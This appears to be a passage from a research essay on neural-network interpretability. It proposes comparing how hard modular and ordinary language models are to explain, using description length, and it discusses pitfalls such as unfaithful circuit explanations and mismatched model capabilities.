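Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing a network as one block takes 1,000 bits. Describing it as ten parts takes 50 bits per part plus 100 bits for the wiring, or 600 in total, which saves 400 bits. If relating the new parts to human concepts takes 150 more bits, the explanation is still 250 bits shorter overall. If it takes 500 more, the explanation is 100 bits longer than it was before the split.

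This would give the matched experiment a second measure of how hard each model is to explain. Researchers could set a limit on error, find the shortest explanation of each model within that limit, and see how its length grows with model size. They could still score an entangled model by treating it as a single block, but the explanation would then be about as long as the model. The measure also isn't biased toward groups of neurons, since the parts can be directions or pieces of weights.

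The proposal is theoretical, and the interpretation term is the hardest to measure. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. That makes the calculation possible but would bias the matched experiment, because if the code gives sparse structures short descriptions, sparse models will get shorter explanations partly by definition. Teams would still have to show that shorter explanations lead to better predictions.

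They also give a theoretical reason to expect short wiring. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of steps, each with only a few inputs. But a network might compute the same function without using that breakdown.

### How the comparison could mislead

Two models with the same loss may have different abilities. If the modular model predicts common words slightly better and rare facts worse, it could be easier to explain because it knows less. Researchers should also compare the two models on separate tasks, or train the ordinary model to copy the modular one's predictions. Copying would match the models more closely, but the ordinary model might also pick up some of the modular one's structure.

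Modular models could also look simple if scorers accept a short label for each module instead of an explanation of what it computes. The requirement to reconstruct each part should prevent this if scorers apply it to every module, not just to the connections between them.

Neat explanations may be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which replicates Gao and colleagues' work, mentions earlier studies in which similar searches found circuits that did well on image tasks in networks with random weights. The matched experiment should therefore include an untrained network, because a method that finds a convincing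 explanation there can't be trusted on the other networks.

The replication also proposes an experiment that takes far fewer resources than the full comparison. Researchers would first change the search so that it finds faithful circuits, then check whether those circuits are still smaller in sparse models. If they weren't, we would lose one of the best pieces of evidence for training models to be interpretable.

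The opposite error is to conclude that an ordinary model has no separable parts just because a method failed to find them. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features, so this judgement can depend heavily on the units researchers choose. The best safeguard is to also test the method on models with known mechanisms. In *MIB*, researchers trained a model to use a particular circuit, and the best method scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As long as methods miss parts of circuits that researchers built in, their failure to find separable parts in ordinary models is weak evidence of entanglement.

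*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later contest on the same benchmark, combining several methods gave better circuits, and more flexible, nonlinear ways of reading activations were better at locating steps like the carry. But flexibility is also a danger, because Gauderis and colleagues point to work showing that, without some limit on how concepts are represented, researchers can match any explanation to any network.

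### Which results would change minds

The strong claim, that neurons must form modules, would gain a lot of support if the gap between ordinary and modular models widened with size on predicting behavior, making edits and finding flaws. The result should hold across several ways of making models modular and several ways of explaining them, because a single tool might happen to suit sparse weights. If ordinary models took two or even ten times as much effort to explain at every size, modules would be useful but not necessary.

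That experiment provides less evidence about the weak claim, because ordinary models may have separable mechanisms that don't match groups of neurons. To test the weak claim, researchers would have to compare similarly capable models that use different numbers of parts on each input. They should count enough parts to recover most of the model's pretraining compute, since a few parts can always explain a little. If explanations took much more work to produce as the number of parts rose, this would support the claim that people need separable mechanisms. The clearest evidence against it would be a faithful explanation of a language model's ability that depends on most of the network at once, much as one average explained the imaginary network in which every unit interacts with every other.

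Hendrycks and Hiscott would have a stronger case if teams with only probes and steering vectors did as well as teams that took the models apart, especially on strange inputs. Wentworth's objection would gain support if the effort required rose steeply in the modular models too, because that would mean readable modules are not enough. If every team failed on both kinds of model, we would learn little about modularity, since the obstacle could be alien concepts, poor tools or too little time.
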